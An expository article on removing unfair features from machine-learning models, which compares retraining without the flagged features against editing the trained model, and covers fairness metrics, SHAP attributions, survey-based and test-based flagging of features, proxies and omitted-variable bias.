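# Removing unfair features and retraining a model, or editing the trained model: accuracy costs and faithfulness to the original decision logic

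## Unfair features and the two ways to remove their influence

Banks, employers and hospitals use machine-learning models, which are fitted to past cases, to predict the outcomes of new ones. Such a model can rely on a characteristic that should not count, such as an applicant's sex, or on other information that reveals it. The model's owner can remove that information and retrain the model, or edit the trained model so that the information no longer affects its predictions. The choice affects how accurate and fair the decisions are, and how much of the original decision logic remains.

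For example, Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, used banks' standard credit-scoring method to build a model from 79,386 car loans that a European bank had issued between 2003 and 2009. The model put a woman's odds of default about 37% below those of an otherwise identical man. It also put the odds for applicants in typically female professions about 40% below those for applicants in gender-neutral ones, and working in a typically female profession makes it more likely that an applicant is a woman.

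A bank in the EU could not lawfully use this model. European equal-treatment rules once let insurers and related financial firms use sex as a factor where statistics supported it, but the European Court of Justice struck down that exception in March 2011. The bank could delete the sex column, and perhaps the profession column, and retrain the model, or it could keep the existing model and neutralise those inputs.

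### Features, labels and proxies

A feature is one recorded fact about a case. In the car-loan data, the features include the price of the car, the down payment, time in employment, marital status, sex and profession. The label is the outcome to predict, here whether the borrower missed two consecutive monthly payments. Training adjusts a model's numerical weights so that its predictions fit the labels of past cases as closely as possible. Andreeva and Matuszyk trained their model on 80% of the loans and tested it on the rest.

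A trained model is a formula with fixed weights. The lender's model is a logistic regression, which adds up one weight for each fact about the applicant and converts the sum into a probability of default. The lender rejects applicants whose probability is above a chosen cut-off. The weight on sex is easy to identify in this formula, but a neural network has no single weight for it because every feature feeds many weights in successive layers.

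A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not, or may not, depend. The list of attributes and the scope of the ban vary by country. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how the company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in rural Finland. The scoring system awarded points by sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, and the man would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Finland's discrimination tribunal prohibited the practice in March 2018.

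In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to disadvantage people on such grounds, but it is disputed whether the Act also covers neutral criteria with unequal effects. In a rule issued on 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation and stated that the Act creates no liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Two organisations sued over the rule in October, according to the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

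This disagreement matters because of proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about a protected attribute, as postcode does for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. The Adult data set, which fairness researchers use very often, holds 48,842 American census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It has a column for sex and another called "relationship", whose entries include "husband" and "wife". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such duplicates redundant encodings and conclude that just ignoring the protected attribute is ineffective. A flagged feature is any feature, whether the protected attribute or a proxy, that people or a statistical test have judged unfair for the model to use. When Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, ran such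 a test on models trained on Adult, it flagged both "sex" and "relationship" every time.

### Unequal outcomes

Most work on fair models concerns distributive fairness, the fairness of outcomes across groups. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and we know who would repay.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals among all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | 24 points |
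| Approvals among those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 5 points |
| Approvals among those who would default | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 20 points |

Demographic parity compares the two groups' approval rates, regardless of who would repay. The gap is 0.24. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay (the true-positive rates), and here the gap is 0.05. Equalized odds also compares approval rates among people who would default (the false-positive rates), where the gap is 0.20. Wang and colleagues average the true-positive and false-positive gaps, which gives 0.125. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, take the larger, which gives 0.20, so an "equalized odds" figure is hard to interpret without knowing the formula. Wang and colleagues treat anything under 0.10 as fair, a convention from the software toolkit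 AI Fairness 360. By that standard, the lender passes on equal opportunity and fails on the other two measures.

The disagreement does not come only from the choice of threshold. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve exactly the 60 men and 40 women who repay. Its equal-opportunity and equalized-odds gaps would be zero, but its demographic-parity gap would still be 0.20. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for this, and also because a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), who also wrote the credit paper, restate in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* the known result that demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration (predicted probabilities that match actual frequencies within each group)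 cannot all hold at once when groups differ in their true repayment rates.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds rely on labels that may be incomplete or biased. A bank observes repayment only for applicants it accepted. In hiring, the label may only record an earlier recruiter's decision, and a model can match such labels equally well for both sexes while repeating the recruiter's prejudice.

### Unequal reasons

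Anyone with the decisions, the labels and the group memberships can compute those gaps without looking inside the model. To see how the model reaches a decision, researchers use feature attribution, a score for how much each feature contributed to one prediction. The most used method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Take a model with two features, sex and income, whose average approval probability is 0.50. For one applicant, knowing only her sex moves the expected output to 0.45, knowing only her income moves it to 0.65, and knowing both gives 0.55. Sex takes off 0.05 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes after income, so SHAP averages the two and gives it −0.075. Income gets +0.125 by the same reckoning. The scores sum to 0.05, exactly the distance between this applicant's prediction and the average. With *d* features the score of feature *j* is

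φ(j) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out *j*, and v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. The scores are evidence and no more than that. In their survey Popoola and Sheppard review experiments in which researchers built discriminatory models that deceived SHAP, and they conclude that explanations computed after the fact cannot certify a model as fair.

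Attribution helps researchers study procedural fairness, the fairness of how decisions are made. Wang and colleagues define it as requiring similar decision logic for similar people from different groups, where decision logic means how the output depends on each input. Popoola and Sheppard give an example of a violation in credit: two applicants with nearly the same finances both get the loan, one because of credit score and income, the other because of employment history and collateral. All the outcome gaps can be zero at a bank that decides this way, but they argue that the bank is still treating the groups differently in the sense that American lending law forbids.

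On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, Popoola and Sheppard paired each person with the most similar person of the other sex who had the same label. With an ordinary neural network, about 69% of people got the same decision as their counterpart but for different reasons, and another 24% got a different decision for different reasons. Three standard methods for equalising outcomes raised the 69% figure to around 90%, so decisions became more alike, but the reasons behind them differed about as much as before.

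I would not lean on the exact percentages.

Wang and colleagues found that the German Credit dataset is too small to yield enough close pairs, so even a model they had built to be procedurally fair scored poorly on it. Some of the difference in reasons may therefore come from imperfect matches. But this problem affects all the methods alike, so it is no reason to think that the outcome-equalising methods improved the reasoning.

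Conversely, a model can take in a protected attribute, apply much the same logic to everyone, and still produce very unequal results. Wang and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a data set of American defendants labelled by whether they re-offended, with race among the inputs. They found no significant difference between the attributions for African-American defendants and those for others. Yet the gap between the two groups in predicted re-offending was 0.239, wider than the 0.132 in the data.

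A model's owner has to decide whether the repair is meant to achieve equal outcomes or equal process. According to *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), training a model for equal outcomes pushes its logic towards favouring the disadvantaged group, to offset the preference in the data. Training for equal process removes the bias that the decision-making itself introduces or amplifies.

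### Two routes, three comparisons

Retraining means deleting the flagged features from the data and fitting a new model from scratch. The new model cannot use the deleted features, but its remaining weights may differ from the old model's. Editing means changing a trained model or its outputs without restarting training from scratch. An owner can train the existing model a little further with a penalty on its use of the flagged features, rewrite some of its rules, or leave the model unchanged and correct its decisions. Hardt and colleagues favoured correcting the decisions, using different cut-offs for different groups, partly because the owner then does not have to modify a complicated training process.

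Accuracy, the share of correct predictions on cases held out from training, is the simplest measure to compare. Where defaults are rare, as with car loans, lenders prefer AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Fairness needs at least two measures, one of outcomes and one of process, for the reasons above.

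The remaining comparison is faithfulness to the original, which is how closely the changed model's decisions and decision logic match those of the model it replaces. Differences in decisions can be measured by churn, the share of individuals whose decision differs between the old model and the new one. Logic is harder to compare, but one way is to compare the models' attributions. Wang and colleagues say they looked beyond retraining because a retrained model's logic may differ significantly from the original's, which "may be undesirable", though they say little about why.

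### Whether the old logic should survive

One reason is validation. A bank or hospital tests a particular model, sets its cut-offs and teaches staff where it goes wrong. If a new model decides differently, even for good reasons, the institution has to redo much of that work. A company that must explain its system's logic has a similar problem, because it has to revise the explanation whenever the logic changes. In the Finnish case, the data protection ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to tell the refused applicant what logic its automated system used, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

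Customers also have an interest in stability, and the decisions they receive can change even when a model's accuracy does not. When Andreeva and Matuszyk refitted the car-loan model without sex, its AUC on the test loans stayed at 0.890. They then looked at unmarried applicants, assuming that the lender rejected 60% of them overall. With sex in the model, it would reject 45% of the women and 71% of the men. Without it, the figures were 54% and 65%. Removing sex would therefore lead to at least 9% of these women being rejected instead of accepted, although they were better payers than the men, and at least 6% of the men being accepted instead of rejected.

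No repair could avoid all of those changes, because some decisions depended on sex. An owner who asks for faithfulness can reasonably ask only that the rest of the logic stay the same, so that the down payment, for example, matters as much as it did before.

Faithfulness to the original logic is worth having only if the rest of that logic is sound. Svea Ekonomi had not looked into the man's income or financial situation, and he had no record of missed payments, so the company's refusal was based on his sex, age, language and address. If the company had removed only the influence of sex, its scoring system would still have marked him down for speaking Finnish.

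Amazon's experimental hiring tool is the harder case, because its faults were less visible. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that the company had trained the tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms. But the models recognised about 50,000 terms, and they also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' CVs. People familiar with the project told Dastin that the edit could not rule out other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. An edited model that stayed faithful to the original would have kept any proxies for sex that nobody had yet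 found. Retraining on the same CVs might not have removed them either.

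## How a feature comes to be flagged as unfair

Retraining and editing both start from a list of features flagged as unfair. The model's owner can draw up the list by asking people what information it is fair to use, or by testing the trained model for features that affect similar people from different groups differently. These two ways of flagging features can produce different lists for the same data.

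### Asking people

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One survey covered nine features of the COMPAS data on re-offending, including the number of prior offences and race. The other concerned data on people whom New York police stopped in 2011, where the task is to predict who is carrying an illegal weapon from 30 features, including height, the precinct and "acting furtively".

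For each data set, 200 workers judged whether every feature was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made the prediction more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made one group, such as African Americans, more likely to get a high-risk rating by mistake. The researchers deliberately left "fair" undefined. They excluded the workers (under 5%) who gave contradictory answers, such as calling a feature unfair in general but fair if it increases disparity.

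Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016), in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, had already put much the same questions about COMPAS to 100 workers. These are the shares who called a feature fair:

| Feature | With no further information | If it raises accuracy | If it increases racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
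| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 71% | 53% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

A majority vote on the first question flags age, gender and race, while a majority vote on the second flags only race. The list therefore depends on whether voters think a feature helps the prediction. They are poorly placed to know this, but the owner can measure it. In the 2018 study, the researchers dealt with this by checking each feature's effect in the data and then counting the answers to the question that matched that effect.

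People also object to features for reasons that have little to do with discrimination. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people about ten topics from the full COMPAS questionnaire, such as school grades and friends' arrests. For half of the topics, most respondents said that using them was unfair. When asked why a topic was fair or unfair, they cited its relevance in 74% of answers. The researchers could predict whether a person would call a topic fair more than 85% of the time from how that person rated it on eight properties, including reliability, privacy and whether people choose it freely. The two properties that concern discrimination, whether the feature widens gaps between groups and whether group membership causes it, did not contribute significantly to the prediction. People could therefore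 easily judge a proxy for group membership to be fair if it looks relevant.

Respondents often disagreed, mostly about facts, such as whether a feature causes re-offending. Those who rated a feature's properties alike usually agreed on whether it was fair, and the researchers hope that data could settle some of the factual disputes. Judgements also varied with politics in the COMPAS survey, where very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did, and the liberal workers' approval fell much further when a feature increased disparity. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes later work that asked about six settings, including bail, loans and insurance rates, and found mostly consistent judgements across them. So the setting may matter less than the choice of people to ask. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) warns that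 the prejudices of the people asked can influence which features are listed as unfair.

### What an approved list costs in accuracy

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues define the process fairness of a model as the share of people who accept every feature it uses:

process fairness(F) = |people who call every feature in F fair| / |all people asked|

A model that uses race can score no higher than 0.21, however little weight it gives race, because only 21% of people accept its use. Adding a feature can never raise the score, and a model with no features gets the maximum score of 1.

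To measure how this kind of fairness affects accuracy, the researchers trained a logistic regression on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine COMPAS features. In the 2016 study, the most accurate model was 68.1% accurate. It used age, gender, race and three counts of past offences, and only 12% of workers accepted all six. The best model without age, gender and race reached 64.5%. A model using only prior offences, which 95% of workers accepted, reached 63.0%, and a model with no features reached 55.6%. Leaving out the three features that the majority rejected lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, more than a quarter of the best model's gain over the model with no features.

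Most of that loss in accuracy seems to come from excluding age. In the 2018 study, the researchers looked for the most accurate model at each permitted level of unfairness. As the limit loosened, accuracy rose sharply when prior offences were allowed, slowly as the charge and juvenile records were added, and sharply again when age was allowed, then levelled off. To include age and stay within the limit, the best model dropped features it had used before, because each added feature brings in some people who object to it. An owner who flagged only race and sex would probably lose little accuracy on these data.

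The police records showed an even clearer trade-off. Their 30 features form more than a billion subsets, too many to train a model on each, so the researchers used a fast approximate search. It works because a person who already objects to one feature in a model isn't counted again for objecting to another, so each extra unfair feature tends to add fewer new objectors than the one before. Where the researchers could also check every subset, the fast search came close to the best answer.

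On both data sets, models with high process fairness also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The researchers attribute this to the approved features correlating very weakly with race, and they do not expect the result to hold in general. A vote gives no protection against an approved feature that is a strong proxy for race.

### Comparing similar people

Wang and colleagues flag features without asking anyone. Their method compares the model's reasons for similar people in two groups. With men and women as the groups, it works as follows:

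1. Pick 50 men at random from the test data. For each, find the most similar woman, meaning the one at the smallest Euclidean distance once all features are on a common scale. Then pick 50 women and find the most similar man for each. This gives 100 pairs.
2. Compute SHAP attributions for everyone in the pairs, so that each person has a list of scores, one per feature.
3. Measure how far the men's 100 lists differ from the women's 100 lists.
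4. Test whether a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

The third step uses maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of points. It needs a similarity function k, which equals 1 for two identical lists and falls exponentially towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k(man, man) + average k(woman, woman) − 2 × average k(man, woman)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.9 among men, 0.9 among women, and 0.3 between a man and a woman. The result is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.2. If the model's decision logic were the same for both groups, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

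The fourth step is a permutation test. It pools the 200 lists, then repeatedly deals them at random into two sets of 100 and recomputes the distance. The p-value is the share of random deals that give a distance at least as large as the original one. Wang and colleagues use this p-value as their measure of procedural fairness and call it GPF_FAE, for group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanations. A value of 0.05 or less means that the model is procedurally unfair. To find the features responsible, they repeat the last two steps on each feature's scores separately and flag every feature with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

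The test can find proxies for sex that nobody identified in advance. The woman most similar to a husband will almost never have "husband" in her own record, so if the model relies on "relationship", that feature's scores will differ even between the best available matches. A feature that the model ignores has a score of zero for everyone, so the test will not flag it, however closely it tracks sex. The list of flagged features therefore applies only to the model tested, and a retrained model needs a new one.

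A simpler check, looking only at the protected attribute's score, can miss unfairness, as *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) shows. In its example, a feature x takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is x squared, so people belong to group 1 or group 4. The model uses only x, so the SHAP score of the protected attribute is exactly zero for everyone. If we add a rule that approves anyone whose x is above 1.5, it approves half of group 4 and nobody in group 1.

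### What the test flagged, and how consistently

Wang and colleagues first tried the test on 10,000 artificial records with four features: a protected attribute, a proxy that copied it with a little noise, and two features unrelated to it. In each of ten runs the test flagged the attribute and the proxy and nothing else. Results on the real data sets were less tidy:

| Data set | Features | Average number flagged | Standard deviation over ten runs |
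|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 14 | 2.8 | 0.92 |
| Dutch (census) | 11 | 2.1 | 1.29 |
| LSAT (law students) | 11 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| COMPAS (re-offending) | 7 | 1.4 | 0.52 |
| German (credit) | 20 | 3.1 | 1.37 |
| KDD (census) | 36 | 5.5 | 2.72 |
| Bank (marketing) | 16 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| Default (credit cards) | 23 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Artificial | 4 | 2.0 | 0.00 |

The researchers deliberately made six of these nine models unfair. For German, KDD, Bank and Default, they resampled favourable cases from the advantaged group until the gap in the data exceeded 0.10. For COMPAS and LSAT, they gave the network a small reward during training for producing unequal outcomes. The counts of flagged features might be lower for models trained normally on those six data sets.

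On Adult, the test flagged "race" and "hours-per-week" only in some runs, unlike "sex" and "relationship". Each run used a new random seed, which changes both the trained network and the people in the pairs. Wang and colleagues take the variation as a sign that different models are unfair through different features, and therefore argue for testing each model. This probably explains some of the variation, but a new sample of pairs can also move a borderline feature across the 0.05 threshold even when the model stays the same.

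Pure false alarms seem to be a smaller problem. A 5% false-alarm rate on the 22 features of Default other than sex would have produced about 11 wrong flags over ten runs, but there were none. This is probably because matching makes the two sets of people more alike than random assignment would. The unstable flags are more likely to mark features with a weak but real difference.

An owner with only one model to repair can run the test on it several times, with fresh pairs each time, to see which flags persist. A run took about four minutes on most of the data sets.

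A p-value below 0.05 also doesn't by itself show how large the unfairness is, because it depends on the number of people compared as well as the size of the difference. With few pairs, the test missed models that the researchers had made unfair. Its results stabilized as they added more, so they chose 100. With many thousands of pairs, even a trivial difference could produce a p-value below 0.05. An owner should look at the attributions themselves before deleting a feature because of its p-value.

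### Small data sets and other attribution methods

The shortage of close pairs in German Credit lowered its score. To check that the test would clear a fair model, the researchers trained one on each data set using only features weakly correlated with the protected attribute. These models scored close to 1.0 on every data set except German Credit, which had only 200 people in its test set and scored 0.525. When the researchers drew pairs from all 1,000 records, the average distance within a pair fell from 2.77 to 2.33 and the score rose to 0.708. On the Dutch census, scores levelled off at about 1,200 people. The researchers recommend using at least 1,000 people.

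A score of 0.525 is still far above 0.05, so on average the test did not flag the fair German model as unfair. But results on German varied widely between runs, and a bank with a few hundred records could not put much trust in a single run. Wang and colleagues suggest generating artificial counterparts when real ones are scarce. They estimate the distribution of the other group's features, draw at least 100 candidates from it and keep the nearest. This improved the results on German, although they still prefer real counterparts when there are enough of them.

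The choice of attribution method is another source of doubt. Wang and colleagues got nearly identical scores when they replaced SHAP with two gradient-based methods, but they made the comparison on logistic regressions, where all three methods compute much the same sum of weights times values, so it is weak evidence about neural networks. The method mattered a great deal when Popoola and Sheppard measured how stable a model's explanations were for two groups in recidivism data. SHAP alone showed no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.96), but an average of SHAP and another method, LIME, showed a significant one (p = 0.002).

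### Whether an unfair feature makes the process unfair

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues consider a model unfair to the extent that it uses features people reject, regardless of how it uses them. Wang and colleagues object that this judges a model's inputs and ignores its logic. Their counterexample is the COMPAS network, which used race but had an average score of 0.619, far above the threshold. The score dropped to 0.001 only when they rewarded unequal outcomes during training. Their own benchmark models assume that fair features produce a fair process, but they reject the claim that an unfair feature must produce an unfair process.

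The counterexample is weaker than it looks. Race seems to add little to the prediction once a model has age and prior offences, so the network may have relied on it only slightly. Even a small influence would not reassure someone who thinks race has no place in a bail decision. A test on 100 pairs can also miss a modest difference.

Because matching compares only similar people, it also hides the groups' differences in features such as prior offences, which presumably caused much of the gap between the two groups in the network's predictions. Mougan and colleagues compare the groups without matching. They call a model's treatment equal only if the SHAP scores have the same distribution in both groups, and they check this by training a second model to predict a person's group from the scores. They treat the features that help it predict the group as suspect.

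The COMPAS network necessarily fails this test because its predictions are distributed differently in the two groups. SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus a constant, so if the scores had the same distribution in both groups, the predictions would too. But the stricter test can also flag any useful feature whose values differ between groups, possibly including prior offences, which 95% of workers considered fair.

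Popoola and Sheppard describe a third kind of test, which changes the protected attribute in a person's record and measures how much the attributions change. It needs no matching and isolates the direct effect of the attribute. But it leaves the proxies unchanged, and it cannot be used for sex if the model does not take sex as an input.

These disagreements affect how much accuracy a repair loses as well as how fair it is. On COMPAS, accuracy fell by 3.6 points when the three features that most workers rejected were left out, and by 0.1 points when the model was retrained without the features flagged by Wang and colleagues' test. The models and inputs differed, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gap is probably due to whether age was among the features removed.

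## What a model learns when the feature is dropped and it is retrained

Retraining a model without a feature fits all the remaining weights again to the same labels, so the result differs from the old model with one term removed. If the deleted feature helped predict those labels, features that correlate with it replace part of its contribution, and the new model may give weight to facts that the original ignored.

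### The formula for the retrained model

Let x stand for a person's remaining features, s for the deleted attribute and Y for the outcome to predict. The original model's output, m(x, s), is the average outcome among people who share both x and s. The retrained model can separate people only by x, so its output is the average outcome among everyone with the same x:

E[Y | x] = Σ over s of P(s | x) × m(x, s)

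Here P(s | x) is the share of people with features x who have attribute s. The formula assumes that training minimises squared error, there is plenty of data, and the model is flexible enough to fit it. The formula also covers yes-or-no outcomes, where the average is a probability. With few records or a rigid type of model, the retrained model only approximates the formula.

The retrained model is a weighted average of the original model's outputs, and the weights are the best available guess at the missing attribute. Training finds this guess without anyone programming it, because the guess reduces the error. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) call E[Y | x] the "unawareness price" and point out that it can discriminate indirectly whenever the attribute and the other features are statistically dependent.

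If the attribute made no difference to the original model's output, the formula gives back the original model and deletion changes nothing. The same happens when the other features reveal the attribute completely. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that if s = g(x) for some function g, any model f(x, s) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes identical decisions without taking s as an input. They consider a perfect encoding unlikely, but partial encodings are common.

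### A worked example

Suppose an employer's model gives each job applicant the score

50 + 10 × skill + 20 × S

where S is a protected attribute, equal to 1 for half of the applicants and 0 for the rest. The data also contain a proxy, P, which equals S for 80% of the people in each group. Skill is unrelated to both. P has no weight in the original model because it adds nothing once S is known.

The employer deletes S and trains a new model to predict the same scores. Among applicants with P = 1, 80% have S = 1, so the missing term is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 points on average. Among those with P = 0, it is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. The new model is

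54 + 10 × skill + 12 × P

and P, which had no weight, now has a weight of 12. The effect on an applicant depends on whether P matches S:

| S | P | Share of applicants | Points from S, original model | Points from P, retrained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 20 | 4 | −16 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0 | 16 | +16 |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 | 4 | +4 |

The average gap between the groups falls from 20 points to 7.2. The mean squared error rises by 64, and four fifths of that increase comes from the 20% of applicants whose P does not match their S. Two people with the same skill and S now score 12 points apart if they differ in P, although the original model scored them equally. If the employer instead kept S during training and averaged it out afterwards, P would still have no weight.

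The strength of the proxy determines both the accuracy cost and the fairness gain:

| P equals S for | Weight on P | Gap between groups | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of people | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 12 | 7.2 | 64 |
| 90% | 16 | 12.8 | 36 |
| 95% | 18 | 16.2 | 19 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

When the deleted attribute matters to the prediction, retraining loses the least accuracy where it removes the least of the attribute's influence. An owner who deletes a feature and sees no loss of accuracy cannot tell from this alone whether the feature never mattered or whether proxies replaced it. In Andreeva and Matuszyk's car-loan data, deleting sex left the AUC unchanged but did not close the gap between men's and women's rejection rates. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in repayment, and some may come from proxies such as profession.

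### Omitted-variable bias

For linear models, statisticians have long known this effect as omitted-variable bias. Suppose the original model gives a feature the weight b and the protected attribute the weight c. Fit a second linear model that predicts the attribute from the remaining features, and call the feature's weight there d. After the attribute is gone, the feature's weight becomes

new weight = b + c × d

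In the worked example, b is 0, c is 20 and d is 0.6, which gives a new weight of 12. A feature with d = 0, such as skill, keeps its old weight. The weights of all other features change, including those of features that nobody considered unfair.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, apply this to loans. In their example, loan officers set the interest rate at a base rate, minus an amount for the applicant's relative salary, minus an amount for race, which is coded as positive for White applicants and negative for others. Postcode plays no part. Salary is unrelated to race, but postcode has a correlation of r with it. A model trained on these rates without race learns

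rate = base rate − salary − r × postcode

where postcode is positive for wealthy neighbourhoods and all features are on a common scale. With r = 0.5, a one-unit difference in postcode changes the rate by half as much as a one-unit difference in race did before. Grabowicz and colleagues compare this to redlining, in which banks refused loans to certain racial groups according to where they lived. Here the same pattern appears without anyone intending it, because the training data record biased decisions and postcode helps to predict them.

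Because of this bias, one can also test whether a feature is a proxy by training the model with and without the protected attribute and seeing whether the feature's weight changes. If the weight hardly changes, the model uses the feature for some reason other than as a proxy for the attribute. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces the idea back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission.

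The test is less reliable for models that penalise large weights. When two features carry the same information, ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, may give each a weight of 0.5. If the owner removes one, the other's weight rises to 1. Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute values of the weights, may give all the weight to either feature, and a small change in the data can switch which feature gets it. A change in weight may therefore result from the penalty rather than from a feature starting to stand in for the attribute.

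### How much the remaining features reveal

In the formula, the result depends on P(s | x), which a model's owner can estimate by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this for popular fairness data sets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. To test how well leaving the attribute out protects a group when the labels are biased against it, they also changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group in the training data, trained models without the attribute, and tested them on unaltered labels.

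The AUC below shows how well the second model tells the two groups apart, and the gaps are differences in true-positive rates.

| Data set | Attribute left out | AUC for predicting it | Gap with original labels | Gap with all favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Adult (census) | Marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Crime in US communities | Race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
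| Adult (census) | Sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Skin images | Skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| German (credit) | Age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS (re-offending) | Race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment) | Race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

On Adult, the most biased training set contained no woman with a high income. The model did not have the sex column, but it had enough proxies for sex to learn that people whose records resemble women's earn little. Changing just a fifth of the high-earning women's labels widened the gap from 0.08 to 0.21.

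On COMPAS and Folktables, where the proxies are weak, even the most extreme bias made no statistically significant difference to the gap. The model could not separate the group with wrong labels from the other group, so the bias lowered the true-positive rates of both. Part of the Folktables result is due to the disadvantaged group making up only 11% of the records, which gives its labels little influence. This explanation does not apply to COMPAS, where the group is 40% of the data.

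Dropping an attribute therefore offers some protection when the other features predict it poorly, but a model trained without it can still reproduce most of the bias in its training labels when they predict it well, as they do for sex in the Adult dataset.

### Joint proxies

An owner might respond by deleting the strongest proxy too. This can make matters worse when two features reveal group membership in combination. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, built an artificial example with three features, each equal to 1 or −1. The outcome is very likely to be favourable when X1 and X2 are equal and very unlikely when they differ. X3 has a slight influence and is unrelated to group membership. The first two features are distributed as follows:

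| | X1 = −1, X2 = −1 | X1 = 1, X2 = −1 | X1 = 1, X2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Group 1 | 5% | 20% | 75% |

A logistic regression was trained on 50,000 records, then retrained without X1. Its discrimination rose from 14.0% to 24.8%, as measured by a divergence that equals zero when predictions have the same distribution in both groups.

In the table, X1 and X2 are equal for 75% of group 0 and 80% of group 1, so a model with both features can treat the groups almost alike. Without X1, the model has to rely on X2, which equals 1 for 15% of group 0 and 75% of group 1. If the groups are the same size, dropping X1 lowers the average predicted probability of a favourable outcome from about 75% to about 65% for group 0 and raises it from about 80% to about 89% for group 1.

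The 14.0% starting figure is doubtful. A logistic regression fitted to the published probabilities gives a divergence of about 1% with both features, so the increase may be larger than Wang, Ustun and Calmon report. With either starting figure, the divergence increases, as they describe.

Deleting X2 as well would make the predictions equal across the groups but leave only X3. Accuracy would fall from over 99% to about 77%, the same as predicting a favourable outcome for everybody.

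### Deleting every proxy

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) uses "suppression" to mean deleting an attribute and every feature highly correlated with it. The accuracy lost depends on how much useful information the deleted features contain.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) proposes that an employer can safely delete any variable correlated with sex if the model's mean accuracy stays the same, and that doing so reduces indirect discrimination. The accuracy condition is reasonable, but a deletion that meets it need not reduce discrimination. Suppose the data in the worked example contained two identical copies of P. Deleting one would not reduce accuracy, but the retrained model would give the other the full weight of 12, and the gap would remain 7.2. An owner who follows this rule also has to check the gap after each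 deletion.

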